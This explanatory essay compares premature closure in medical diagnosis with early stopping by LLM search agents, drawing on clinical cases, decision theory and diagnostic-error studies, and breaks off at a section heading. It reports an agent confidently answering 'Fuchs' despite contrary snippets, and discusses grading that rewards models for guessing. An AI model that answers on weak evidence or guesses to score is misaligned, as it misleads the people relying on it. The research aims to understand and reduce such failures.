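# Premature closure in language model agents and lessons from diagnostic error research

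## Premature closure and how a search agent works

Premature closure is a medical term for accepting a diagnosis before testing it enough. Researchers who study diagnostic error consider it one of the most common faults in doctors' reasoning. A search agent is a language model that issues queries, opens documents and decides when to answer. Like a doctor, it gathers evidence piece by piece, often finds a plausible answer early, and can stop without looking further. Agents might therefore make the same mistake, and the remedies that medicine has tried might help them.

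### Two cases

Maurier and Barnes (2020), in *Premature Closure*, describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department after fainting during exercise. His pulse was slow, and his electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) showed changes that can indicate heart trouble. The physician suspected a heart problem, gave aspirin and the anticoagulant heparin, and ordered an ultrasound of the heart. In the preceding months, the man had gone to the emergency department several times after similar faints, all of which had led to falls and head injuries. The physician did not get that history from the patient, his partner or the medical record. A CT scan of the brain, taken before he received heparin, showed a small bleed, but it is unclear whether the physician looked at the scan. While waiting for the ultrasound, the man grew drowsy. A second scan showed a large bleed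 pressing on the brain, and he later died.

The agent case is less serious but follows the same pattern. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of an agent that had to name a rabbi who worked for two congregations, Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The agent began with five queries about the rabbis of each congregation. One result named Stephen Fuchs, senior rabbi at Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. Every later query in the printed log combines Fuchs's name with Keneseth Israel. These queries turned up only weak evidence (a sermon, a wedding at which he had officiated, and a listing that placed him at a different temple), but the agent answered "Fuchs".

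The right answer was Abraham J. Feldman, who served Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and Beth Israel from 1925 to 1968. Ko and colleagues also show a second run on the same question, in which the agent had a running table of evidence. That agent issued a single query naming both congregations but no rabbi, and Feldman was the first result. The first agent could have issued the same query, just as the physician could have asked about earlier falls.

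### What the term covers

Maurier and Barnes define premature closure as accepting a diagnosis before it is objectively established and before the alternatives are "fully investigated". No working doctor could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A more usable definition is accepting an answer before adequately seeking or considering the evidence that could overturn it. The hardest part of applying this definition is judging how much search is adequate, which depends partly on the time and resources that more search would take.

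Under this definition, a premature answer can still be right. Some diseases show no sign that anyone could have found in time, so a wrong answer isn't always premature.

Several terms are easily confused with premature closure, and a case in *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) helps to separate them. A 61-year-old man had burning pain and numbness in his left foot. His doctor attributed it to nerve damage (peripheral neuropathy), but the likely cause was a diseased artery, and the man eventually lost the leg. Etchells places the premature closure at the first visit, when the doctor did not consider the arteries at all.

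The patient then came back six times in two months, getting worse, but the diagnosis did not change. This is *anchoring*, giving too much weight to whatever came first. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour the answer one already holds. A doctor who asks this patient about tingling in the painful foot will probably hear "yes", which fits neuropathy and arterial disease about equally well. It would be better to ask whether the other foot hurts too, because neuropathy usually affects both feet and a "no" would count against it.

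The term *satisfaction of search* comes from radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review article, describes it as a tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities after identifying a first probable diagnosis. The error is missing a second abnormality, even if the first is real.

A well-known analysis of 100 diagnostic errors, summarised in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, puts faulty knowledge in a separate class from faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. The distinction is hard to apply in practice. For example, bleeding inside the skull can alter an ECG. Maurier and Barnes cite a study in which a quarter of patients with confirmed bleeding showed one of the ECG changes that doctors associate with heart problems. A physician who does not know this could study the tracing at length and see no reason to doubt the first diagnosis.

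Writers on diagnostic error do not strictly separate terms such as anchoring and premature closure. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning, lists those two in a single row of its table of biases. The reviewers in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* found 25 different biases in 30 emergency cases, typically five or six per case. When reviewers assign that many biases to one case, the count for any single bias is weak evidence about what caused the errors.

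Researchers also disagree about what premature closure is. Maurier and Barnes call it a cognitive bias, and Awanzo and Thompson (2025) list it as one in their literature review, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, disagree. They argue that doctors stop early because misleading information has made them confident in a wrong hypothesis, and that doctors who know the diseases well enough resist such information. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, agrees with them in treating premature closure as a convenient label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis. Norman also doubts that the doctor's response to misleading information is a bias, since a perfectly rational reasoner would also shift towards a diagnosis when a finding suggests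 it.

The dispute matters because a reminder to pause might help if doctors have a general habit of stopping too soon, but probably will not if they lack knowledge. Experiments on early wrong diagnoses are relevant to this question. For agents, it seems safest to use "premature closure" only to describe a pattern in what the agent did, without assuming that a human-like tendency caused it.

### The loop of a search agent

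A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into a search agent, developers wrap it in a program that watches for requests to use a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Ko and colleagues describe the usual design, which follows a 2022 framework called ReAct. Each turn has some written reasoning (τ), an action (a) and an observation (o), meaning whatever the tool returns. After T turns the search record is

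H_T = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, …, τ_T, a_T)

where the last action, a_T, is the answer. At each turn the model generates its next reasoning and action from the record so far:

τ_t, a_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1})

Here π is the model's probability distribution over what to write next. This matters for closure because, under this formula, a candidate's name stays in the record once it enters and can influence every later query.

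Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, use a very simple version of the loop. In one task, the agent must find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium, a fictional event, in 2003. It reasons about what to look for and sends the query "Stellenbrook Symposium 2003 director". A keyword search ranks the documents and returns up to three, each with a title and a snippet of about nine words. In the logged example, one snippet gives the director as "Maren ..." and another as "Ines ...", both cut off before the surname. The agent uses a second tool to open the full text of these two documents in turn. It must then either continue or answer, and in this example it answered that its sources conflict.

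The agent had no real choice by then, because one search and two openings use up the three calls that Xiao and Yu allow on that task. Their other tasks allow eight or twelve calls, while Ko and colleagues allow up to 100 turns and ten web pages per search.

Within the budget, the agent usually decides when to stop. Xiao and Yu's instruction reads "When you are confident, give your final answer", and nothing outside the agent checks the reasons for that confidence, which may be weak. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write user documentation, cites earlier work called CaRT, which showed that models may stop by superficial rules, such as the number of turns taken, instead of checking for a decisive fact.

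### Where contrary evidence gets lost

Disconfirming evidence would lower the probability of the currently favoured answer. Xiao and Yu's measurements separate three stages at which an agent can miss it. The evidence is *not retrieved* if no query returns it, *not opened* if a query returns it but the agent does not open it, and *not heeded* if the agent opens it and still answers wrongly. The fainting case arguably has all three. The physician never drew out the history of head injuries, may never have looked at the scan, and saw the ECG without recognising what it could mean.

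In the rabbi case, the agent did not retrieve the evidence about Feldman. A search for Fuchs's name mostly returns pages that mention Fuchs, and a page about a rabbi who retired in 1968 is unlikely to be one of them. The agent could have run many more searches like this without finding Feldman.

A loss at the second stage is likely but not certain. In the printed log, the agent opened no pages, so there is no record of what they contained. According to one of the first results, eight rabbis had led Keneseth Israel since 1861, but the snippet broke off after a few names. The full list might not have included Feldman, who went there as an assistant, but the absence of Fuchs would have been informative enough. The page about the wedding might also have shown whether Fuchs was on the congregation's staff or a guest.

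The agent treated Fuchs as having served at Keneseth Israel despite seeing some contrary evidence. A snippet listed Fuchs at a temple in Sanibel and a different rabbi, Stacy Rigler, at Keneseth Israel. Officiating at a wedding is also not the same as working for a congregation.

The evaluator made the same mistake as the agent. Ko and colleagues use a second language model to go through each search record and mark every condition in the question as satisfied, refuted or unknown. It marked the Keneseth Israel condition as satisfied because of the wedding. It faulted the answer on the date condition because one search result described Fuchs starting a job in Florida in the summer of 2024, which does not obviously refute anything. The evaluator was right that the answer should not have been accepted, but its stated reason looks wrong. This is a single example, and human annotators mostly agreed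 with the evaluator when Ko and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts. Still, it shows that deciding whether an agent ignored a piece of evidence takes judgement, and that a model judging the agent can make the same mistake.

Ko and colleagues call a final answer *underverified* if the evidence the agent retrieved refutes or fails to support at least one required condition. Like a premature diagnosis, an underverified answer can be correct. Two of the failure patterns they describe roughly match the stages above. In a *premature exit*, the agent answers without addressing some condition, so it often never retrieved evidence on that condition. In an *overlooked refutation*, the agent retrieved contradicting evidence but does not reject the answer, which is a failure to heed.

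The boundary between the second and third stages is blurry because a search snippet can show an agent part of a document it hasn't opened. In the Stellenbrook example, an agent could learn from the snippets alone that the sources disagree.

The first two losses are premature closure in the strict sense if the agent had calls left and could have found the evidence with an ordinary query or by opening one more document. If the document is missing from the collection, the search tool ranks it out of reach, or the budget runs out, the answer may be wrong, but the agent did not close too early. A loss at the third stage is premature closure if the evidence appeared in the results but played no part in the reasoning, because the agent never considered it. If the agent weighed the evidence and wrongly discounted it, the fault is poor judgement, perhaps anchoring, and more searching would not obviously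 fix it. Often the only way to distinguish these cases is to read the agent's written reasoning, which may not include everything that shaped the answer.

The rabbi case fits the strict sense because the agent stopped looking for anyone else after it found Fuchs. It kept searching, but two successive rounds of queries returned the same results. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of closure, for agents and presumably for doctors who order test after test on a single hypothesis.

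Reviews of real cases show how such errors arise in practice, but the reviewers know how each case ended. Newman-Toker (2013) warns in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* that this invites hindsight bias. Experiments that plant a wrong lead can show that the lead caused the error, and search records can show at which stage the agent lost the contrary evidence. A study can also isolate the third stage by giving a model the evidence but no search tools, as one part of *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) does. Any remaining error then cannot come from a failure to find or open a document.

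## When stopping a search is a mistake

Calling a stop premature requires a standard for how much search is enough, and decision theory offers a fairly exact one. Another search is worth making if the expected benefit of possibly changing the answer outweighs the search's drawbacks, such as the time it takes. A stop is premature if the searcher could have made such a search but didn't. Reading a result already on the screen counts as a search that takes very little effort.

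### The value of information

Let K stand for the possible states of the world (the diseases a patient might have, say), a for the available choices, and U(a, K) for how good choice a is if K is true. Someone who decides now picks the choice with the best expected outcome, which is worth

V_now = max_a Σ_K P(K) U(a, K)

Someone who sees a result e before deciding can expect

V_later = Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_K P(K | e) U(a, K)

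The value of the information from another search is V_later − V_now, the expected value of deciding after that search minus the expected value of deciding now. The agent should search again if this difference is larger than the value of the resources the search would use.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof that this value is never negative. A person who decides now must make one choice for every possible result, while a person who waits can choose differently for each. Being able to do so cannot hurt on average, and it helps only if at least one result would change the choice. The theorem is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

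"On average" matters because true information can still mislead. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so the person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it is either sunny or windy, which raises the average value of going out to 10, so they go out. It is windy, and they get 6 instead of 8. Looking was still the right decision given what they knew beforehand. Applying the rule means judging a stop in the same way, by what the searcher knew at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight bias.

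Pettigrew also describes when to stop. If someone only wants to make a particular decision well, further inquiry is irrational once every remaining source of evidence either would not change the choice or would take too many resources to consult. Someone who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake will nearly always have something left to check.

*The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) defines a search agent's goal as the probability of a right answer minus λ times the total cost of its searches. The weight λ sets how much a search must improve accuracy, relative to its cost, to be worth running, and it should depend on the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question, and criticises existing methods for relying on confidence thresholds or ignoring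 differences in stakes.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to say which of two rabbis worked for a congregation. It gives one of them a probability of 0.80 and can make one more query before answering. The figures are invented, but the two queries it can choose between resemble ones available to the agent in the rabbi case.

The agent could open a list of the congregation's rabbis. If the favoured answer is wrong, the list leaves out the favoured man with probability 0.9. Lists are sometimes incomplete, so it also leaves him out with probability 0.1 if the answer is right. The chance that he is missing is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. By Bayes' rule, his absence lowers the probability of the favoured answer to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and the agent should switch to the other rabbi. If the list includes him, the probability rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97.

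The other option is to search for the man's name together with the congregation's. If the answer is right, this search has a 0.95 probability of returning a page that seems to support it. The probability is still 0.90 if the answer is wrong, because rabbis preach and officiate at congregations that do not employ them.

| Query and result | Chance of this result | Favoured answer afterwards | Best choice |
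|---|---|---|---|
| List leaves him out | 0.26 | 0.31 | Switch |
| List includes him | 0.74 | 0.97 | Keep |
| Name search finds support | 0.94 | 0.81 | Keep |
| Name search finds none | 0.06 | 0.67 | Keep |

If the agent checks the list, it answers correctly when the man served and is listed (probability 0.72) or when he did not serve and is not listed (0.18). This raises its expected accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90, so the query is worth making if the resources it uses are worth less than a tenth of the value of a correct answer. The name search has no value here, because neither of its results would change the agent's answer and expected accuracy would stay at 0.80.

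More searching therefore helps only if the query can distinguish between the candidates. Repeating a query that distinguishes them poorly helps little. If the results were independent, the agent should switch answers only after three name searches in a row found no support. That would happen about three times in 10,000, and the three searches together would add about a hundredth of a percentage point to its accuracy. The agent would nearly always see pages that seemed to support its answer.

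The example also shows why confidence is a poor guide to stopping. The agent is 80% confident in both cases, but should make one query and skip the other. An instruction to answer "when you are confident", such as Xiao and Yu's, cannot distinguish the two cases. *CaRT* (2025), which concerns training models to stop at the right time, treats each step as a choice between continuing and terminating. This leaves out the choice of what to look for, and the value of continuing depends on that choice. Under the rule, searching too much is also a mistake, and agents make it too. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that they often keep querying sources they have judged useless.

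The example assumes that the agent will respond correctly to what it finds, a condition that Skyrms makes explicit in the general theorem. If the agent opened the list but overlooked half of the contradictions, its accuracy would rise only to 0.85, and if it ignored all of them, its accuracy would not rise at all.

The example also has only one rival. If four rivals shared the remaining 0.20 equally, a contradiction would leave the favourite at 0.31 and each rival at 0.17. The favourite would still be the best guess, so an agent that looked only one query ahead would consider the list worthless. But the contradiction would be a good reason to start searching for the others. This is closer to the rabbi case, in which the agent had no particular rival in mind. A sensible stopping rule has to account for the further searches that a result would make worthwhile.

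Finally, the example considers only whether the diagnosis is named correctly, but a doctor also has to choose a treatment. If the weak test lowers the probability of the leading diagnosis from 0.80 to 0.67, that diagnosis still leads, but the drop might be enough to rule out a dangerous drug, so the test could be worth doing.

### The case for "good enough"

Real searchers rarely have these numbers. A doctor would need to know how likely each result of each test is under each disease, and how much harm a delay would do. Simon made a similar criticism of economic theories of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity, and that they generally do not know what resources a search will require.

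Simon's example is a person selling a house who receives offers one after another. Working out the best price to accept on each day would require almost complete information about future offers. Instead, the seller can decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it. This approach later became known as *satisficing*. The acceptable level, which Simon calls the aspiration level, rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. A searcher who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the set of options.

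This is a serious defence of stopping early, since a doctor in a busy emergency department and an agent with a limited budget both have to use some rule of this kind. But unlike a seller, who can see the price in an offer, a doctor or an agent cannot see whether an answer is right and has to judge it by the evidence. "Good enough" must therefore mean that the evidence meets some standard, and some standards are nearly useless. In the worked example, 90% of wrong answers would pass a standard that required only a page linking the man to the congregation.

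Lowering the standard when the search gets hard is also riskier for questions of fact than for house prices, because a seller who accepts a lower price still sells the house, while an agent that accepts weaker evidence may get the answer wrong. The agent in the rabbi case settled for weak evidence about Fuchs when it would have done better to consider more candidates.

### Tests that can prove an answer wrong

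People are often advised to look for disconfirming evidence, but this advice is easy to misread. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, explain why, using an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try 6, 8, 10, hear "yes", and grow more confident. The actual rule was any increasing numbers. Wason concluded that people seek confirmation.

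Klayman and Ha call this a *positive test*, meaning a check of a case that one expects to fit. They point out that a positive test can refute a hypothesis. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing by 2" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and heard "no". In the original experiment, the true rule was any increasing triple, which includes every triple that increases by 2, so no positive test of that guess could produce a "no". Only a triple that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could reveal the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on a version of the task, acknowledges the same limit on what positive testing shows.

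Satisfaction of search in radiology has the same structure as Wason's task. If a scan shows a fracture and a tumour, the hypothesis "there is a fracture" is true but incomplete. Examining the fracture more carefully will not reveal the tumour.

In many other situations, positive tests are the better choice. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 1% of people. The hypothesis then wrongly includes as many people as it wrongly leaves out, but the doctor can find the first group among 1% of the population and must look for the second among the other 99%. A positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to expose an error. Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses concern uncommon things like this, so a habit of positive testing is often reasonable, even if people don't know why it works.

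They attribute the problem to questions that get the same answer whether or not the hypothesis is true. In one set of studies, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party, which introverts can answer too. Asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, but the answer is informative. The name search in the worked example is like the party question. The agent can still check its favoured candidate, as opening the list does, but it needs a test that he would probably fail if he were the wrong man.

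### When a search finds nothing

When an agent looks for contrary evidence and finds none, how much this should reassure it depends on how likely the search was to find such evidence if it existed. Suppose a search has a 0.9 probability of finding a contradiction if the favoured answer is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. An empty result then raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.80 to 0.97. But these figures assume that the collection covers the subject and that the search tool can reach the relevant documents. If there is only a 50% chance of that, both search probabilities halve, and an empty result raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.87. If the chance is 10%, it rises only to 0.81.

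Repeated searches of the same collection share this weakness. If the collection were certain to cover the subject, a second empty result would raise the probability above 0.99. When there is only an even chance of coverage, the probability rises from 0.87 to just 0.88, because each empty result also makes it more likely that the collection has nothing on the subject. Laboratories can measure how often a medical test misses a disease, but an agent searching the open web usually has no comparable figure. It should therefore treat an empty result as weak evidence unless it has found a source that ought to be complete, such as a full staff list.

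Empty results are more informative about whether to keep searching in the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or get it from a human. After each failure, another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting time it would save, exceeds its cost. In one example, an agent waiting for the human's reply stops searching after five failures.

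Kausik and colleagues use a related signal. Their program detects queries that resemble earlier ones and return few new passages, and if this continues for several rounds, it makes the agent answer. This reduced the text that the models processed by up to 39% without reducing accuracy. But searches can stop returning new material while the answer is still poorly supported. This also happened in the rabbi case, where a rule like this might have produced the wrong answer sooner. A lack of new results is a reason to change the query, and it justifies answering only if no better query is available.

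### Does grading teach models to stop early?

One possible explanation for premature answers is how developers test and train models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of grading. The paper adds that a search tool does not remove the incentive, since a guess can still earn the point when the search fails.

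The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A wrong answer then loses t/(1 − t) points, or nine points when t is 0.9, and "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The argument implies that an agent will name somebody when its search has failed, where a careful researcher would leave the question open. It doesn't imply that the agent will stop searching while useful queries remain. Right-or-wrong grading rewards accuracy, and in the worked example the list raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.90. If searching has no downside for the agent, the best strategy is to make every query that might change the answer and then guess. The argument also doesn't explain why an agent would ignore a contradiction it has read, because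 a good guesser would switch to the more likely candidate.

Grading can affect when an agent stops if searches are penalized. Under a target of 0.9, the agent in the example should say "I don't know" at first, for a score of zero. If it opens the list, it has a 0.74 chance of becoming confident enough to answer, and its expected score rises to 0.54. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same query raised the expected score by only 0.10. An agent that lost 0.2 points per query would open the list only under the 0.9 target. Right-or-wrong grading rewards checking too little if, in actual use, a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

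Kausik and colleagues suggest a more direct cause of early stopping. They conjecture, but do not test, that the data used to train models to follow instructions mostly rewards answering as soon as a plausible answer appears. If they are right, models should stop early even when searches carry no penalty.

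## What reviews of diagnostic errors show

Much of the reputation of premature closure comes from one study. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, looked for the causes of 100 diagnostic errors and found premature closure more often than any other cause. They started from cases they already knew had gone wrong, as most later reviewers have.

### Three studies of causes

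Graber and colleagues found their cases through voluntary reports, hospitals' quality assurance work and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They reviewed the records of each case and, where possible, interviewed the people who provided the care. Most of the errors were serious. Ninety involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

In seven cases, the only causes were ones that nobody could be blamed for. Among the other 93, system-related factors such as poor communication or inefficient procedures contributed to 65 errors, and cognitive factors contributed to 74, so 46 cases had both kinds of cause, 28 had only cognitive ones and 19 had only system-related ones. The 93 cases involved 548 separate factors, nearly six per case, so premature closure was rarely the whole explanation. Graber and colleagues class premature closure as a fault of synthesis, meaning that the doctor put the available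 information together badly. Faults of synthesis were the most common cognitive problem, while lack of knowledge was uncommon.

For *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022) asked 130 physicians at seven meetings about their own most memorable diagnostic error. The physicians took three minutes to recall the error and 20 minutes to describe it. They also marked which of ten biases had contributed, using a sheet that explained each one. Premature closure was marked by 76 physicians (58.5%) and anchoring by 78, and physicians marked about three biases on average. These answers depend heavily on memory, because the median participant was 45 years old but the median error dated from only four years after medical school.

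*Diagnostic errors by medical students* avoided that problem by recording errors as they happened. Researchers in Munich gave 88 students eight simulated cases of breathlessness. The students chose which findings to open, and after each case they explained their diagnosis in writing. They got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. One researcher assigned a single cause to each error, and a second, who coded 11% of the explanations, mostly agreed. Premature closure accounted for 29 errors (10%), far fewer than poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray (75), or inadequate knowledge (49).

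The software also logged what each student opened, which shows roughly at what stage they missed the decisive evidence. In about a third of the misdiagnoses, the student had not opened an important finding. In the rest, the student had opened everything important and still got the answer wrong. The proportions varied widely between cases. Of the 28 students who missed an inflammation of the heart muscle, 19 had skipped a key finding, compared with only 10 of the 72 who missed a heart rhythm disorder. Most of those 72 had probably looked at the electrocardiogram and misread it, so more searching would not have helped them.

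### Counting rules and overlapping labels

The gap between 58.5% in Japan and 10% in Munich comes partly from the counting rules. Physicians who pick three biases at random from a list of ten will pick each one about 30% of the time. A coder who assigns one of eight causes at random will use each one 12.5% of the time. Premature closure was therefore about twice as common as expected by chance in Japan and slightly less common than expected in Munich.

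The Munich researchers compare their results with those of Graber and colleagues and suggest that premature closure becomes more dominant as doctors gain expertise. This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the Munich team allowed only one cause per error, while Graber's team found nearly six.

The ten biases in the Japanese survey did not include a lack of knowledge, although Watari and colleagues report that residents (doctors in their first two years of training) considered a lack of knowledge and experience the most important factor.

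The labels also overlap. Suppose a student skips the test that would have settled the case. Under the Munich scheme, this is faulty knowledge if the student did not know that the diagnosis required the test, *faulty context generation* if the student did not see why it mattered for this patient, and premature closure if the student was not considering the disease that the test would reveal. The coder has only the written explanation to tell these apart.

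These categories can be hard to tell apart. In one error that the researchers coded as premature closure, a student diagnosed a blood clot in the lung in a patient who was hyperventilating, and cited the risk factors, the sudden onset and the patient's youth. Another coder could reasonably have said that the student gave those clues too much weight, which was a separate category.

A doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has nearly always dropped the right one or never thought of it, so the label "failed to consider alternatives" fits most wrong diagnoses almost by definition, whatever their cause. The Munich researchers raise a similar concern about the 100 internal medicine cases, where the reviewers may have mistaken some gaps in knowledge for premature closure because the records did not reveal those gaps.

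### What happens when the diagnosis is right

Suppose reviewers find early stopping in 60% of errors. This is strong evidence that stopping early is dangerous if doctors do it in only 10% of the cases they get right, but no evidence if they do it in 60% of those cases too. Reviewers who look only at errors cannot tell which is true.

Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) included both kinds of case in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*. They collected the records of 247 consecutive patients with breathlessness in five Dutch hospitals. Four recently retired specialists in internal medicine compared each record with an agreed list of diagnostic steps and noted any faults, such as a question the doctor did not ask or a test the doctor did not order.

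| Record | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | 28 | 135 | 17% |
| No fault | 6 | 78 | 7% |

About five out of six records with a fault had no diagnostic error, although records with an error contained more faults on average (4.7, compared with 1.9 in the others). A reviewer who looked only at the 34 errors would find faults in 28 of them (82%) and might mistakenly conclude that faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong diagnosis.

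The Dutch reviewers counted many faults besides premature closure, including tests that doctors forgot, but some of the faults do match it. When asked about a missing blood test for clots, one doctor said, "I already had a diagnosis for the patient." The 100 internal medicine cases seem unusual by comparison, since 90 of them involved an injury, while only 8 of the 34 Dutch errors were associated with harm to the patient.

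In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017), Prakash, Bihari and colleagues had two assessors review videos of 70 simulated emergencies in which first-year doctors treated a mannequin. The assessors marked premature closure in 55 sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57. Since the doctors missed the correct diagnosis in only 13 sessions, they must have reached it in at least 42 of the 55 sessions with premature closure.

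Taken at face value, this means early stopping usually led to the right answer, but there are two reasons to be cautious. The assessors scored premature closure with two questions, one of which asked whether the doctor had anchored on a salient feature early on, so the score partly measured anchoring. The assessors may also have expected too much searching. In one scenario, a diabetic patient had dangerously low blood sugar, and a doctor who recognises that should probably treat it at once instead of listing alternatives.

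### How the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers of past errors also know how each case ended. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters, using physicians recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members should know the common biases well. According to a summary by Sherbino and Frank in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, 113 people responded, 71 were eligible and 37 took part. Sherbino also co-wrote the study.

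Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and marked on a list the biases they thought were present. The ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The description of how the doctor had reached the diagnosis was the same in both versions.

The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct one. Depending on the bias, they reported it between 73% and 125% more often when the ending implied an incorrect diagnosis. They also judged that a diagnostic error had occurred 60% of the time after those endings and 8% of the time after the others. The difference in error judgments is less troubling, because on the usual definition a wrong diagnosis is an error however careful the doctor was. But the number of biases should have stayed the same,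 because the doctor's reasoning was identical in both versions.

The physicians did not agree on which biases were present either. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the proportion of judgements on which raters agree and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the individual biases, kappa ranged from 0.000 to 0.044.

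Correcting for chance makes a large difference. In the Dutch record review, pairs of reviewers agreed 76% of the time on whether a record contained any fault, but they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.28.

Norman, who co-wrote the study, cites the lack of agreement between raters as one of several weaknesses in research on diagnostic biases. The study was small, however, and Sherbino and Frank note that the cases may have lacked detail and that the literature defines the biases unclearly. Preparation can help, as when the two assessors of the simulated emergencies practised together on ten sessions and then agreed well on every error except overconfidence. But raters who agree may share a mistaken standard, and they still know the outcome however much they practise. The safest conclusion is that experts cannot reliably identify particular biases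 from a written case, though doctors may still often stop too early.

A more recent experiment deals more closely with premature closure. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to give each of six cases a mark out of ten. In every case, the trainee failed to consider or test for a plausible alternative. One trainee, for example, treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. The patient recovered on antibiotics in one version of the case and got worse because of a clot in the other.

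The average mark was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's diagnostic process, not the result. The supervisors criticised the reasoning more when the patient did badly, and a reader could not have told from their comments that the outcome was responsible. Marking the trainee a second time, after writing the comments, made no significant difference.

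Hindsight could also have affected the Dutch record review, because the reviewers read the files about four months after the patients went home. Zwaan and colleagues argue that it had little effect, since most of the records with faults contained no error. This supports the total number of faults more than the link between faults and errors, because the reviewers may have looked harder for faults in the cases that ended badly.

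### Labelling an agent's failures

Anyone who sorts an agent's failed searches by cause faces the same problems. In the rabbi case, a reader who knows that the answer is Feldman will find the repeated queries about Fuchs narrow, but might have seen the same queries as careful checking if the answer had been Fuchs.

The problem is easier to solve for agents than for doctors. The search record shows what the agent did, so researchers don't have to rely on interviews months later. They can collect successful runs as easily as failed ones, mix the two, and remove the correct answer and the grade before labelling. They can also cut the record off just before the final answer and ask whether another query would have been worth making. A language model used for labelling needs the same precautions, although it may still know the correct answer from its training.

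Labels should also describe something visible in the record. Two readers can check whether an agent opened a document that contradicts its answer, but they will probably disagree about whether the agent showed confirmation bias. "Underverified answer", the category Ko and colleagues use, is useful because a reader can apply it without knowing the right answer.

Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, recommend rating cases that remain unclear on a scale instead of as yes or no. They describe a woman of 48 who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel but, to spare her a CT scan, suggested she first try a constipation medicine and come back if it failed. She returned the next day, and a scan showed a blockage that needed surgery. Most of the experts who discussed the case would have called this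 a delayed diagnosis if a blockage had been likely on the first day, but waiting could have been good practice if a blockage had been very unlikely. Whether an agent stopped too early similarly depends on how likely the alternatives were when it stopped.

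## Experiments on early wrong diagnoses

Experimenters can get closer than case reviewers to showing whether an early wrong idea causes an error, because they can write a case in several versions, some with a misleading finding and some without. Case reviews cannot show this because nobody sees the same doctor handle the same patient without the wrong idea. The experiments show fairly clearly that misleading findings cause errors, but less clearly that doctors make these errors by stopping too soon.

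### A misleading finding, early or late

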